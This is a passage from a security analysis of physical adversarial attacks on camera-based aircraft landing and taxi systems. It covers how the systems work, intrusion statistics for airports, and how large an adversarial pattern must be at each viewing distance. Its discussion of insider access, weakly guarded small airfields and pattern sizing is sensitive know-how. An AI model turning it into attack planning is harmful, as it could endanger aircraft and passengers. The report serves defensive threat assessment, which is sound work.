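# How realistic physical attacks on aircraft vision systems are

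## What aircraft cameras do near a runway and how they could be attacked

Aircraft vision systems use a camera and software to find airport features, such as a runway or a painted taxiway line, and work out the aircraft's position relative to them. Recent systems rely on neural networks, which are programs that learn their task from many example images instead of following rules written by an engineer. A specially computed pattern can make a neural network give a wrong output, even where a person would notice only an odd poster or a patch of paint. Security researchers have demonstrated this on many vision networks and have asked whether it could happen to an aircraft. Some engineers reply that no attacker could meet the necessary conditions at an airport.

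Two camera functions matter for that dispute. On approach, a network finds the runway in the image, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from it. On the ground, a network measures the aircraft's heading and its distance from a painted centreline, so a pilot or an autopilot can follow the line.

### From a camera frame to landing guidance

Daedalean, a Swiss company, developed the landing system with the fullest public description and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes the system in enough detail to trace how it processes a single camera frame.

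A forward-facing camera takes six images a second, each of 3,000 by 4,096 pixels. A neural network called the runway detector searches the whole image and draws a box around any runway it finds. Conventional tracking software then follows the box from frame to frame. Once the system has locked on to the chosen runway, the software cuts out the area around the box and rescales it to 128 by 128 pixels. The resulting image has about 16,000 pixels, down from 12.3 million in the original.

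Another network, the runway extractor, turns this small picture into six numbers: the two coordinates of the point where the runway's edges would meet if extended, three angles that describe the runway's lines, and the distance in pixels to the runway's near end. Six is the right number because an aircraft's position and orientation each have three dimensions.

The image alone doesn't give the distance to the runway, because a wide runway far away and a narrow one close by can look identical. In the simplest case, a runway *W* metres wide at distance *D* covers *w* = *fW*/*D* pixels, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. The software therefore needs *W* to calculate *D*, and takes it from a database. During the flight tests, one database entry was slightly wrong, and the system underestimated both its distance from the runway and its height above it. If an attack made the network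 underestimate the runway's width in the image by 5 per cent, the computed distance would be about 5 per cent too long.

A filter then combines the estimates from successive frames, so one bad estimate has less effect. Finally, the software compares the filtered position with the glide path, the descent line to the runway, which is usually about 3 degrees above the horizontal. It outputs the sideways and vertical deviations in the same form that a pilot gets from a radio landing aid. Daedalean specified the system for daylight and clear weather, between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (about 3.7 km and 560 m) from the runway.

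Other groups use much the same chain. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public set of synthetic runway images, adopts three stages directly inspired by Daedalean's: a box around the runway, key points inside the box, and a position computed from the key points. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard borrowed from satellite navigation. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so the software can check whether the corners are consistent with each other. It rejects the frame if no position and orientation could produce the corners the network outputs. This should catch one badly misplaced corner, but it cannot catch an error that moves all four corners to where they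 would appear from another plausible position, because they would still be consistent.

The output can go to a pilot or to an autopilot. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses Daedalean's system as a worked example in its guidance on machine learning. There, a cockpit display shows the deviations and a picture of the runway, and the pilot flies the aircraft and decides whether to land. EASA places the system in Level 1A, "human augmentation", its lowest class of automation, because it offers information without suggesting an action. The software switches its guidance off when the image looks unlike the training data or the estimated uncertainty is high. Even so, EASA judges that the system could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". Connecting it to an autopilot would involve more severe failure conditions and probably a higher level. Balduzzi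 and colleagues also examine an aircraft with no human in the loop, where the deviations feed the autopilot and a wrong one would affect the steering with no pilot to disregard it.

### Following a centreline on the ground

Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, EASA's other worked example of a cockpit system used at airports, has far more authority. It receives the taxi clearance from ground control by radio, reads it back and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it operates the thrust, nosewheel steering and brakes. One crew member monitors it instead of steering, and the crew can override or disconnect it at any time. EASA classifies it as Level 2A, meaning that the machine carries out a predefined task under human supervision.

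"Computer vision based auto-taxi" may depend less on cameras than its name suggests. EASA's summary of the functions includes centreline detection, but in the detailed description a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detects obstacles, and cameras to classify them have yet to be added. The description dates from May 2024 at the latest, because AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reported on the guidance that month. Boeing may have changed the sensors since.

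*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simpler design, a hypothetical aid that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrinks the image to a grey grid of 8 by 16 cells, each set to the average of the brightest pixels in the matching part of the picture. A small network uses the grid to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system converts these into a correction, and the autopilot steers. Following a taxiway centreline would require the same two measurements.

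Paul and colleagues rate incorrect steering by this system as catastrophic. They propose three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each with its own network. This design protects against a broken camera, but less well against a deceptive marking on the ground, because all three cameras would see it. However, the marking would have to work from three viewpoints at once.

### What is in service in late 2026

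None of these systems appears to be in routine civil service. Airbus has worked on camera-based landing since 2018, and Airbus (2026) describes its current version, shown in Paris in June, as "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". Airbus (2023) announced that an earlier project, DragonFly, had tested automatic landing and taxi assistance on an A350-1000 test aircraft. Its successor, Optimate, has done its ground trials on an electric truck with an airliner's controls. Aerospace America reported 250 hours of testing at three airports, including Charles de Gaulle in Paris, with lidar and two cameras on the truck. Airbus (2024) also listed inertial and GPS equipment, so the camera is one source among several. Airline pilots still steer by hand when they taxi.

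Daedalean's landing guidance has flown more, though only in tests. In March 2021, Daedalean tested it on eighteen approaches in Florida in a Cessna 182, with FAA staff aboard. The company's chief executive, Luuk van Dijk, described it in AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022) as pilot assistance for now and a building block for full autonomy later. One of the company's staff told Vertical, a helicopter magazine, that it had more recently flown a Bell OH-58 helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite signals, finishing with optical landing guidance. On that helicopter, the vision-based navigation feeds a flight management system linked to the autopilot. Destinus (2026), which bought Daedalean in January 2026, said that civil work would continue while defence work sped up.

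Boeing has also reached the demonstration stage. Warwick reported in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that a Cessna Caravan carried the automated taxi system at NASA's Ames Research Center. Boeing says its partnership with EASA is a way to explore onboard machine learning and test the requirements that will govern it.

Other uses of machine learning are closer to certification than camera-guided landing. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve first a warning against running off the end of a runway, and then the detection of other aircraft. Daedalean's first candidate is a traffic detector called PilotEye, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. AIN (2025) reported that the company hoped for approval by the end of 2025, though approval of the detector would not put camera-guided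 landing into service.

An aircraft can fly and land itself without using a camera to find the runway, so two autonomous flights reported in 2026 are not evidence that camera guidance is already in use. *Merlin Completes Autonomous Landing At EAA AirVenture Oshkosh* (Walsh, 2026) covers a landing at an air show in July. *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (AirPro News, 2026) reports that a Joby aircraft crossed the United States without any control input from its safety pilot.

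Airliners have landed automatically for decades by following the radio beams of an instrument landing system (ILS), which transmits from beside the runway. Other systems use satellite navigation, corrected with data from a ground station or additional satellites. Paint on a runway does not affect a radio receiver, so claims about physical attacks on cameras do not apply to these systems. Cameras still work when satellite signals are jammed, which is much of the case for using them. Airbus wants to use cameras as an additional, independent source of position and to bring automatic landing to airports without ground equipment. A deceptive pattern would matter most at those airports, where the aircraft may have little else to check the camera against.

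### Kinds of attack

A physical attack tries to mislead a vision system by changing the scene in front of the camera. In a digital attack, the researcher alters the image file directly. Digital tests are cheap and easy to repeat because nobody has to print, place or photograph anything, and they can expose a real weakness in a network. They are much weaker evidence that an attack would work at an airport, because the altered pixels reach the network exactly as the researcher computed them, unaffected by distance, the lens or weather.

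Most physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a visible pattern computed to make a network give a wrong output when the pattern is in view. A white-box attacker has the network's internal parameters, the numbers set by training, and can calculate how each part of the pattern affects the output. (Daedalean's runway extractor contains four networks with more than two million parameters each.) A black-box attacker does not have the parameters and has to learn from the network's responses or develop the pattern on a substitute network.

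A substitute network helps an attacker only if the pattern transfers, meaning that it also works against networks it wasn't made for. Bougacha and colleagues observe that most earlier papers on vision-based landing released neither their trained models nor their code, and they publish their own models partly to fill that gap. An outsider can therefore study a research network in full, but would need transfer to affect a manufacturer's private one. Transfer also matters within a single product. Daedalean averages the outputs of four networks that differ only in their random starting values, and Balduzzi and colleagues caution that developers must justify any assumption that such networks do not fail together.

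Attackers could pursue three different aims, and a success at one is poor evidence for the others.

If an attacker hides the runway from the detector, the guidance never starts, or it stops. A pilot using the system as an aid then lands by eye or makes a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. The same failure occurred without an attacker at the end of the 2021 tests, when the detector failed to find the runway in low light outside the system's specified limits and the guidance did not engage.

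An attack that shifts the estimated position is harder to notice. The system finds the right runway but gets the six numbers wrong, so the display can show the aircraft on the glide path when it is actually above, below or to one side of the path. EASA points out that developers can find such discrepancies by comparing the output with GPS and ILS, where available. On the ground, the equivalent attack makes the centreline appear a metre or two from its true position.

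Creating a false runway means making the detector report a runway where none exists. Balduzzi and colleagues recorded a natural case, when their system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that looked like the two ends of a runway. The aircraft was cruising between airports, and the error had no consequences. The system gives guidance only after matching what it detects to a runway in its database, so a convincing fake in the wrong place might have little effect. Extra runways can still interfere with guidance. On two approaches in Florida, the system detected several runways, including a parallel one, could not establish a track on the correct one, and gave no guidance.

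### What a realistic attack has to achieve

Whichever aim the attacker chooses, a physical attack on one of these systems has to meet five conditions on the same approach or taxi run:

1. Access. Someone has to put the pattern where the camera will see it, and it has to stay there until the aircraft comes.
2. Enough pixels. The pattern has to cover enough of the image for its detail to reach the network, including after any cropping and shrinking.
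3. Survival across views. The aircraft moves, so the pattern has to work over a range of distances and angles.
4. Survival of image degradation. Printing, sunlight, haze and motion blur all change the pattern before the network receives it.
5. An effect that lasts. The wrong output has to outlive the filter and the other checks, and continue long enough to change what the pilot or autopilot does.

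The chance of meeting all five is no higher than the chance of meeting the hardest one. Estimating the five separately and multiplying them is unreliable, though, because they depend on one another. For example, a larger pattern covers more pixels and tolerates more blur, but is also harder to bring to an airport and easier for staff to notice.

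## Who can reach the runway, the taxiways and the approach path

Intruders get onto runways and taxiways every year, at both large airports and small airfields. The best-documented ones were protesters, trespassers and wayward drivers, and none of them left a pattern to mislead a camera. Whether someone could do so depends on where they act from. An outsider can get airside, meaning inside the airport's security boundary, and a worker with a badge is already there. Someone on public land under the approach, or someone using a light or a drone from a distance, doesn't need to cross the boundary.

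### Outsiders inside the boundary

The broadest official count covers the United States, where the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees security at about 440 commercial airports and keeps a database of security events. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), searched the database for events likely to involve an airport's perimeter or its controlled doors and gates. It found 2,406 in fiscal 2009 and 2,840 in fiscal 2015 (*Aviation Security*, 2016). The later figure averages between six and seven per airport. TSA changed its reporting categories in October 2012, so some of the increase may come from new definitions.

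Few of these events put a stranger on a runway. The database includes events as different as a drunk driver crashing through a fence and a baggage handler smuggling drugs. GAO warned that its totals could be too high or too low, because the categories it searched include unrelated events and other categories may hold relevant ones. Reporting is also incomplete. FCW's *TSA reporting on security breaches has gaps, IG says* (2012) describes an inspector general's audit which found that only 42 per cent of the breaches in individual airports' files appeared in TSA's central record. No database can include an intruder whom nobody noticed, which is the case that matters most for a hidden pattern.

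Counts of outer perimeter breaches alone are much lower. The Associated Press (AP) found 345 at 31 US airports between the start of 2004 and February 2016, Peninsula Daily News reported. That is just under one per airport per year. The airports said many of the intruders did not get far into the airfield.

Sottile's *A death on Denver airport's runway highlights the challenge* cites a more recent figure for runways and taxiways, 70 "vehicle/pedestrian deviations" in the FAA's data for the first quarter of 2026. The FAA's term covers any vehicle or person on foot that enters a runway or taxiway without the controllers' permission, so the count includes airport staff who take a wrong turn and leaves out airfields without controllers. William Rankin, an airport management researcher at the Florida Institute of Technology, told CNN that the public data show between zero and five pedestrian incursions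 in an average year.

Britain publishes a smaller count for military airfields. Ministers told Parliament of three detected break-ins at Royal Air Force (RAF) sites in 2022, five in 2023, six in 2024 and eight in 2025, according to UK Defence Journal. Here too, better surveillance would raise the number of detected break-ins even if the number of intruders stayed the same.

### What intruders reached and when staff noticed

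In July 2024 the German climate group Letzte Generation (Last Generation) entered two airports on successive days. At Cologne/Bonn, five people glued themselves to a taxiway early in the morning. The airport suspended flights for about three hours, cancelled 31 and diverted six, as Newsday (2024) reported from police and airport statements. (An airport spokesperson placed the protesters on the runway, so the exact surface is uncertain.)

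The next day the group got into Frankfurt, Germany's busiest airport. DW's *Frankfurt airport* (2024) reports that police detained eight people and airlines cancelled about 170 of the day's 1,400 flights. An airport spokesperson told AFP that the first runway reopened after two hours (CapeTowner, 2024). The German airports association, ADV, estimated that the protest had directly affected more than 30,000 passengers (*„Letzte Generation“ legt Flugverkehr in Frankfurt kurzfristig lahm*, 2024).

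Both protests are good evidence that untrained people can reach the surfaces in view of an aircraft's camera. They are poor evidence about detection, because the protesters wanted staff to find them and stayed where they were. An attacker placing a pattern needs to go unnoticed, because staff stop traffic once they notice an intruder, and the pattern can't mislead aircraft if the runway is closed.

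The break-in at RAF Brize Norton, a British air base, on 20 June 2025 comes closer to what such an attacker would need, because the intruders applied paint and got away. Palestine Action, a protest group the government has since banned, said two of its members had defaced two military aircraft and left without being detained, according to Sabbagh (2025) in *Pro-Palestine protesters deface two aircraft in RAF base break-in*. A defence minister confirmed that paint had damaged two Voyager transport and refuelling aircraft. He told Parliament that planned operations had continued, according to Westminster Brief's *UK Military Base Protection*.

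No official figure for how long the break-in took to detect appears to be public. *Four arrested over pro-Palestine vandalism at UK air base* (Tamsut, 2025) reported the first four arrests a week later. Chapman and Godley (2026), in *Five people deny Palestine Action RAF Brize Norton airbase break-in*, reported damage estimates from £1.7 million to nearly £15 million, not-guilty pleas from five defendants, and a trial due to start on 18 January 2027. The case is limited as a guide to camera attacks because sprayed paint on a parked aircraft only has to be visible, whereas an adversarial patch has to keep its computed shapes and colours and go unnoticed while aircraft continue to land.

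A fatal collision at Denver in May 2026 gives the clearest evidence of how quickly someone can reach a runway. An intruder got there in less than three minutes, and a departing airliner struck and killed him. Airport officials learned that he was on the runway only when the pilot reported the collision, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Denver runway fatality reveals a weakness in airport security* (2026). But he was there very briefly, and somebody fixing a large sheet to the ground or painting a design would be in the open for far longer.

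Staff also find breaches without finding an intruder. Associated Press' *German authorities investigate a hole cut into a fence at Leipzig airport* (2026) reported that staff discovered the hole on the night of 17 October 2026, and that emergency teams searched the grounds and found nobody. A pattern left by an intruder would also have to go unnoticed during a search like that.

Aviation experts disagreed about what airports should do after the death in Denver. Steven Wallace, a former director of accident investigations at the FAA, called it a one-off that would not justify costly fences across the country. Jim Hall, a former head of the US accident investigation board, feared imitators and wanted more staff and surveillance. Neither claimed that a perimeter could keep out every determined person, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the airport's chief executive saying much the same. An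 engineer who dismisses physical attacks because "nobody can get onto a runway" is therefore relying on a claim that none of the three made.

### Workers with a badge

An attacker with an airport badge does not have to break in. TSA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation use the term "insider threat" for aviation workers who exploit their credentials, access and knowledge of procedures for gain or to do damage, and GAO reports that both agencies rank it among aviation security's most pressing concerns. In June 2015, one TSA programme of largely random checks found 50 worker-related events, including workers trying to enter areas without authorisation or carrying prohibited items. A baggage handler in Atlanta allegedly used his credentials to bring guns into the passenger area repeatedly in 2014. GAO recommended in 2020 that TSA develop a strategic plan with goals and objectives for its insider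 threat programme.

None of this concerns runway markings, and most badge holders work in terminals, baggage halls or around parked aircraft. A much smaller group goes onto runways and taxiways to paint, repair, clean or inspect them. These workers have vehicles and materials, and a reason to be there while the surface is closed to traffic. One of them could make a bigger and more durable change than a trespasser could. Colleagues might take the change for routine work, and it could last for days, until someone compared the surface with the approved marking plan.

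Runway and taxiway marking work normally involves a crew, a scheduled closure and a check before the surface reopens, so a lone worker would have to deceive colleagues who know what the markings should look like. An insider attack is still plausible, and it is the hardest kind to rule out on grounds of access. But the insider would also have to know how to compute a pattern to fool the vision system, or work with someone who does, and that combination of access and skill is rare.

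### Public land under the approach

At some airports, public land lies very close to the path of landing aircraft. In May 2026 a Boeing 767 approaching Newark, New Jersey, struck a light pole on a motorway beside the runway and damaged a lorry. US accident investigators found that it had been flying too low and too slowly, according to Michigan Public's *NTSB says United jet was too slow and too low in Newark* (2026). Even an aircraft on a 3-degree glide path is only about 41 metres up when it is 500 metres from the start of the runway, assuming it crosses that point at the usual height of about 15 metres.

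Land under the approach path is the easiest position to get access to, and it gives an attacker the most time. A person who owns or rents land there can put something large on it without trespassing. Airport staff do not routinely inspect a neighbour's roof or field, so the object could stay for weeks or months, until a pilot complained or a local authority intervened.

Once Daedalean's system has found the runway, it works only from a crop of the image around it, which can exclude a pattern placed short of the runway. Suppose a pattern lies 500 metres short of a runway 2,500 metres long. When the aircraft is 3.7 km from the runway, the pattern appears about half a degree below the runway's near end, and the runway spans about 1.3 degrees from top to bottom, so a generous crop might include both. At 1 km, the gap is 3.8 degrees and the runway spans only 2.7 degrees, so a crop with the same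 proportions would leave the pattern out.

Someone on public land might interfere with the system's search for the runway, but is much less likely to shift the position that the system calculates from it. A false runway on that land would also have to match the airport database before the system used it for guidance. Public land is nearly useless for attacking a system that follows a taxiway centreline, because that system's camera measures paint on the ground just in front of the aircraft.

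### Light and drones

People outside airports point lasers at aircraft about thirty times a day in the United States. Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, 14 per cent fewer than the year before, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). Another FAA page lists 7,398 strikes in 2016 and a peak of 13,304 in 2023. Pilots have reported 337 injuries since the FAA began tracking reports in 2010.

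The FAA's laser figures count reports, and the agency credits a strong reporting culture among pilots for its data. One person with a laser may cause several reports, while beams that miss or go unreported add nothing to the total. A beam that reached only a camera might never be counted. The totals also cover aircraft in every phase of flight, so they don't show how many attacks targeted landings.

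The figures do show that many people are able and willing to shine a light at an aircraft from a place where nobody stops them. A bright beam in the lens could wash out the image and hide the runway. To shift the estimated position, an attacker would have to project a controlled pattern over a long distance onto or beside the runway, on a surface that may be in full sun. Daedalean specified its system for daylight, when such projection is hardest. Light leaves no trace once the attacker switches it off, but it works only while the attacker is there, and the crew may well see it.

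Drones also reach the approach path. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month from pilots, the public and police, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The quarterly total rose from 320 in the first quarter of 2026 to 601 in the second, but it was 617 in the second quarter of 2025, according to *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026). The increase in early 2026 was therefore mostly due to warmer weather.

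Counts of drone sightings can be too high, because observers can mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone and several people can report the same object. They can also be too low, because a small drone can go unseen. NASA runs a separate database of close calls, but it holds only what pilots and other aviation workers choose to submit, according to Inquirer Plus. Some encounters are clearly serious. In late June 2026 the crew of an airliner arriving at Newark reported a near miss, and a few days later a collision was reported near New York's JFK airport, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In August 2026 somebody tried to attack Leipzig airport with a drone carrying explosives. German authorities blamed Russia, which denied it, the Associated Press reported.

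A drone could carry only a small pattern into the camera's view. It would also have to hold a useful position relative to an aircraft moving at about 60 or 70 metres per second, and a drone sighting near a runway is a reason to stop landings. An attacker outside the fence could also, for example, send false radio or satellite navigation signals, which do not require the target to have a camera.

### How often staff inspect a runway

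The inspection schedule is the first limit on how long a pattern could lie on a runway. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the worldwide minimum in Annex 14 to its founding convention. Staff must inspect runways, taxiways and aprons at least twice a day at aerodromes built for larger aircraft, and at least once a day at those built for smaller ones. In the United States, Part 139 of the federal aviation regulations requires airports with regular airline service to carry out inspections daily, after an accident or incident, and when construction or bad weather might have changed the surface. Many busy airports exceed these minimums.

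If inspections are evenly spaced and a change is made at a random time, the next inspection comes on average six hours later with two inspections a day, or twelve hours later with one. The longest possible waits are twice as long. These are upper estimates for a busy airport, because pilots also look at the pavement. Frankfurt has 1,400 flights a day, about one a minute, each with at least one pilot looking at the pavement ahead.

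An inspector usually drives along the surface looking for debris, broken pavement, failed lights, worn markings and animals. Staff would remove a loose sheet several metres across as dangerous debris, even if they didn't suspect a deception. Fresh paint in an unexpected place should also be easy to notice from the vehicle. A small or faint mark might pass as a repair, a stain or a streak of tyre rubber, because airports do not train inspectors to look for images aimed at neural networks. An attacker's ability to exploit this depends on how small a pattern can be and still work.

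### Small airfields

Camera-based landing could help most at airports without radio landing aids, but many of these are small airports, which have the weakest protection. The TSA security rules for commercial airports and the federal requirement for daily inspections generally do not cover airfields used only for general aviation, which GAO defines as all civil flying other than scheduled passenger and cargo services. The TSA totals therefore omit most intrusions at these airfields, and an airfield without a tower has no controllers to report a person on the runway.

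In August 2026, eighteen teenagers on electric bicycles rode onto the runway at Oakland Southwest, a small airfield near Detroit, as a pilot was trying to land. The pilot, rather than a guard or controller, had to react, and broke off the landing. Officials were still trying to identify the riders the following week, according to King (2026), in *E-Bike-Riding Teenagers Invade Airport Runway, Forcing Pilot To Abort Landing*.

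Rankin points out that a bigger airport has a longer perimeter and more remote corners. Denver's site covers 53 square miles (about 137 square km). But a large airport also has patrols, controllers, maintenance crews and a constant stream of pilots. At a quiet airfield, hours can pass without anyone looking closely at the runway, and a painted mark might last until a local pilot asked about it.

Light traffic also makes an attack harder, because a pattern does nothing until an aircraft with a vulnerable camera system arrives, and in late 2026 almost none exist outside test programmes. Suppose an airfield has twenty landings a day and one aircraft in twenty uses camera guidance. The pattern would wait about a day for each target, and nineteen other pilots would land over it in the meantime and might notice it. An attacker who knew the schedule of a particular aircraft, such as a regular cargo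 flight, could shorten that wait. Difficulty of access is therefore least likely to stop an attack at small airfields with predictable autonomous flights.

### Reaching a surface and leaving a pattern on it

No public official assessment establishes how seriously to take these attacks. EASA commissioned a study of how physical and digital security threats affect aircraft safety. The researchers developed 36 threat scenarios from ICAO's list of global security risks and matched each with existing security measures. The public summary, EASA's *Identification of the Main Security Threats and Scenarios*, does not mention vision systems, and the agency restricts the full report to a selected group. The summary does identify the gradual replacement of ground-based navigation aids as a change that later work should consider. It is not evidence that regulators have examined camera attacks and dismissed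 them, or that they have accepted the danger as real.

In documented cases, outsiders have reached runways and taxiways, lasers have reached cockpits, and drones have reached approach paths. A maintenance worker could plausibly alter a marking, or a landowner could display a large pattern under an approach, but the documented cases include neither. A stranger putting a large pattern on an active runway and leaving it there unnoticed is the scenario people usually have in mind, but it is the most doubtful form of access.

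Placing a pattern would take more time and material than the Denver intrusion, in which the man had nothing to leave in place and needed less than three minutes without a response. The pattern has to stay in place until the right aircraft arrives, which could take hours, and every pilot or inspector who passes in the meantime could notice it. Larger patterns are harder to install and easier to see. Doubling a pattern's width and length quadruples the paint or sheeting to carry and, roughly, the time spent in the open. Banner vinyl weighs about half a kilogram per square metre, so a sheet 10 metres square weighs about 50 kg, and it would have to lie flat in wind and jet blast.

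## How large a pattern must be at each viewing distance

A sheet 10 metres square is awkward to carry onto a runway, but in the image from an approaching aircraft 3 km away, it is only about 12 pixels wide and less than one pixel high. Two short formulas give these figures, and they work for the camera, distance and pattern size in any claimed attack.

### From metres to pixels

The focal length in pixels, *f*, measures how strongly a camera magnifies. For an ordinary lens, *f* is half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the field of view. A camera with 4,096 pixels across 60 degrees has an *f* of 2,048/tan 30°, or about 3,547.

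The earlier formula for a runway's width in the image, *fW*/*D*, works for any object *W* metres wide at distance *D*. It also gives the image height of anything upright that faces the camera, such as a billboard, if *W* is the object's height.

A marking on the ground needs a different formula for its height in the image, because the camera sees it almost edge-on. A marking *L* metres long in the direction of flight covers about *fL* sin(*a*)/*D* pixels from top to bottom, where *a* is the depression angle, the angle below the horizontal at which the camera sees the marking. On a 3-degree glide path, sin(*a*) is 0.052, so foreshortening makes the marking look about 1/19 as tall as an upright object of the same length.

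| Distance | Flat pattern, 10 × 10 m | Upright board, 10 × 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 12 × 0.6 pixels | 12 × 12 pixels |
| 1,000 m | 35 × 1.9 pixels | 35 × 35 pixels |
| 300 m | 118 × 6 pixels | 118 × 118 pixels |

The number of pixels a pattern covers, or pixels on target, falls with the square of the distance. The flat pattern covers about 730 pixels at 300 m, 66 at 1,000 m and 7 at 3,000 m. The flat pattern would have to be 190 m long to look as tall as the upright board.

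These figures assume the pattern is at the point where the glide path meets the ground. An aircraft normally crosses the start of the runway about 15 m up, so 300 m before that it is about 31 m up, and the camera sees the near end of the runway at almost 6 degrees below the horizontal. A 10 m pattern there would be about 12 pixels tall instead of 6. The camera would see a pattern a kilometre further along the runway at only 1.4 degrees, and from much further away, so the near end is the best place for a flat pattern. A steep approach also helps an attacker. Balduzzi and colleagues specified Daedalean's system for angles from 2.5 to 8 degrees, and at 8 degrees a flat pattern looks a seventh of its real length.

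Upright surfaces avoid the problem, but they are hard to use at an airport. Airports keep the ground beside a runway clear of solid obstacles, except for necessary equipment built to break on impact. A 10 m board would also alarm pilots as a collision hazard, whatever was printed on it. A wall or steep roof under the approach path could face the aircraft, but it may fall outside the image crop around the runway.

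### Runway markings as a yardstick

Airports already paint large shapes on runways for pilots to see from the air, and their sizes give a sense of scale. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public set of runway images, describes the usual layout. A line marks the threshold, where the part of the runway available for landing begins. A row of stripes known as the "piano" follows, and then the runway's number. A pair of rectangles, one on each side of the centreline, marks the aiming point about 300 m past the threshold.

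On a runway 150 feet (46 m) wide, the FAA standard calls for twelve threshold stripes, each about 46 m long and 1.75 m wide. The two aiming point marks are each about 46 m long and 9 m wide, and a numeral is about 18 m long and 6 m wide. ICAO's standard allows smaller markings, with threshold stripes at least 30 m long and numerals at least 9 m long. With the same example camera and a 3-degree viewing angle, the FAA markings have the following apparent sizes.

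| Marking (width × length) | At 3,000 m | At 1,000 m | At 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stripe, 1.75 × 46 m | 2 × 2.8 pixels | 6 × 8.5 pixels | 21 × 28 pixels |
| Aiming point mark, 9 × 46 m | 11 × 2.8 pixels | 32 × 8.5 pixels | 108 × 28 pixels |
| Numeral, 6 × 18 m | 7 × 1.1 pixels | 22 × 3.4 pixels | 72 × 11 pixels |

The numerals are three times as long as they are wide because pilots see them at a shallow angle. Road authorities stretch the words they paint on roads for the same reason. The stretching only partly makes up for foreshortening. A printed numeral might be one and a half times as tall as it is wide. For a runway numeral 6 m wide to have those proportions when seen from 3 degrees, it would have to be about 170 m long.

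A 10 m square pattern is barely half as long as a numeral, and at 1,000 m even the numeral is a blur 22 pixels wide and 3 or 4 tall. A pattern with more detail than a numeral must therefore be bigger than a numeral for the camera to capture that detail. A small pattern might still work, because a neural network might react to a shape that no person could read.

### Detail finer than a pixel

Each pixel records roughly the average colour of the part of the scene that falls on it. If a light stripe and a dark stripe both fall within one pixel, the camera records a shade in between, and no later processing of that image can bring back the stripes. To show them separately, the camera needs at least one pixel for each stripe. This requirement is called the sampling limit.

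At 1,000 m, one pixel of the example camera covers 28 cm across a runway and 5.4 m along it. A 10 m pattern therefore spans fewer than two pixels along the runway, which is too few for even one light band and one dark band. At 300 m, a pixel covers 8.5 cm by 1.6 m, so the same pattern has room for about six bands.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) applies the limit to patches on vehicle roofs, seen from above by a drone. Each patch is a grid of coloured squares, with *R* squares along a side of *s* metres. If each camera pixel covers *g* metres, then *Rg*/*s* squares fit across one pixel. In the paper's example, the patch has 256 squares along a 2 m side and each pixel covers 5.6 cm, so about 7 squares fit across a pixel, or about 51 in its whole area. The camera therefore records the 256 columns of squares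 in about 36 columns of pixels.

Shrestha and colleagues deal with this by blurring the patch while they compute it, so that the attack doesn't depend on detail the camera can't record. An attacker at an airport could do the same and use only broad shapes. The camera records broad shapes more reliably, but there are fewer of them to adjust, so the attacker has less control over the network's output.

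The drone looks almost straight down, so its camera records a patch equally well in both directions. A flat pattern on a runway has to be far longer to match that. For *n* pixels each way, it has to be *nD*/*f* metres wide and *nD*/(*f* sin *a*) metres long. With *n* = 36, the pattern has to be:

- 3 m wide and 58 m long at 300 m
- 10 m wide and 190 m long at 1,000 m
- 30 m wide and 580 m long at 3,000 m

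The pattern for 1,000 m would weigh nearly a tonne if printed on banner vinyl, and if painted it would cover about twice the area of all twelve threshold stripes. Thirty-six pixels is not a proven minimum, and the number needed depends on the network and on the error the attacker wants. Even with only 18 pixels in each direction, the pattern for 1,000 m would be 5 m wide and 97 m long.

### What real and simulated landing cameras record

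The example camera is sharper than those used in most public research. Ducoffe and colleagues made the LARD images mainly with Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders satellite imagery from any chosen position. Their training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways, each 2,448 by 2,648 pixels, taken between 3 and 0.08 nautical miles (5.6 km and 150 m) from the aiming point. They also hand-labelled 103 frames from videos of real landings. The vast majority of the boxes around the runways are larger than 25 by 25 pixels, which the team considers enough for a person to detect a runway.

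Bougacha and colleagues produced about 110,000 images for LARD 2.0 with five tools, including two flight simulators. These images are smaller, at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and the published sample settings use a 60-degree field of view. The distances run from 6,000 m to 280 m before the threshold.

The third camera flew on Daedalean's test aircraft, and Balduzzi and colleagues name its model and lens. FLIR's *Specifications and Frame Rates* lists pixels 3.45 micrometres wide, and Vital Vision Technology's *VS-0828HV* lists a focal length of 8 mm for the lens. Dividing the focal length by the pixel width gives an *f* of about 2,319 pixels, and the field of view is about 83 degrees. The flight-test camera has as many pixels across as the example camera but a wider view, so each object covers about a third fewer pixels from side to side.

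The next table shows how a flat 10 m square, seen at 3 degrees, would appear at the limits of each distance range. A 60-degree field of view is assumed because users of the original LARD generator choose their own.

| Images | *f* (pixels) | Pattern at the far limit | Pattern at the near limit |
|---|---|---|---|
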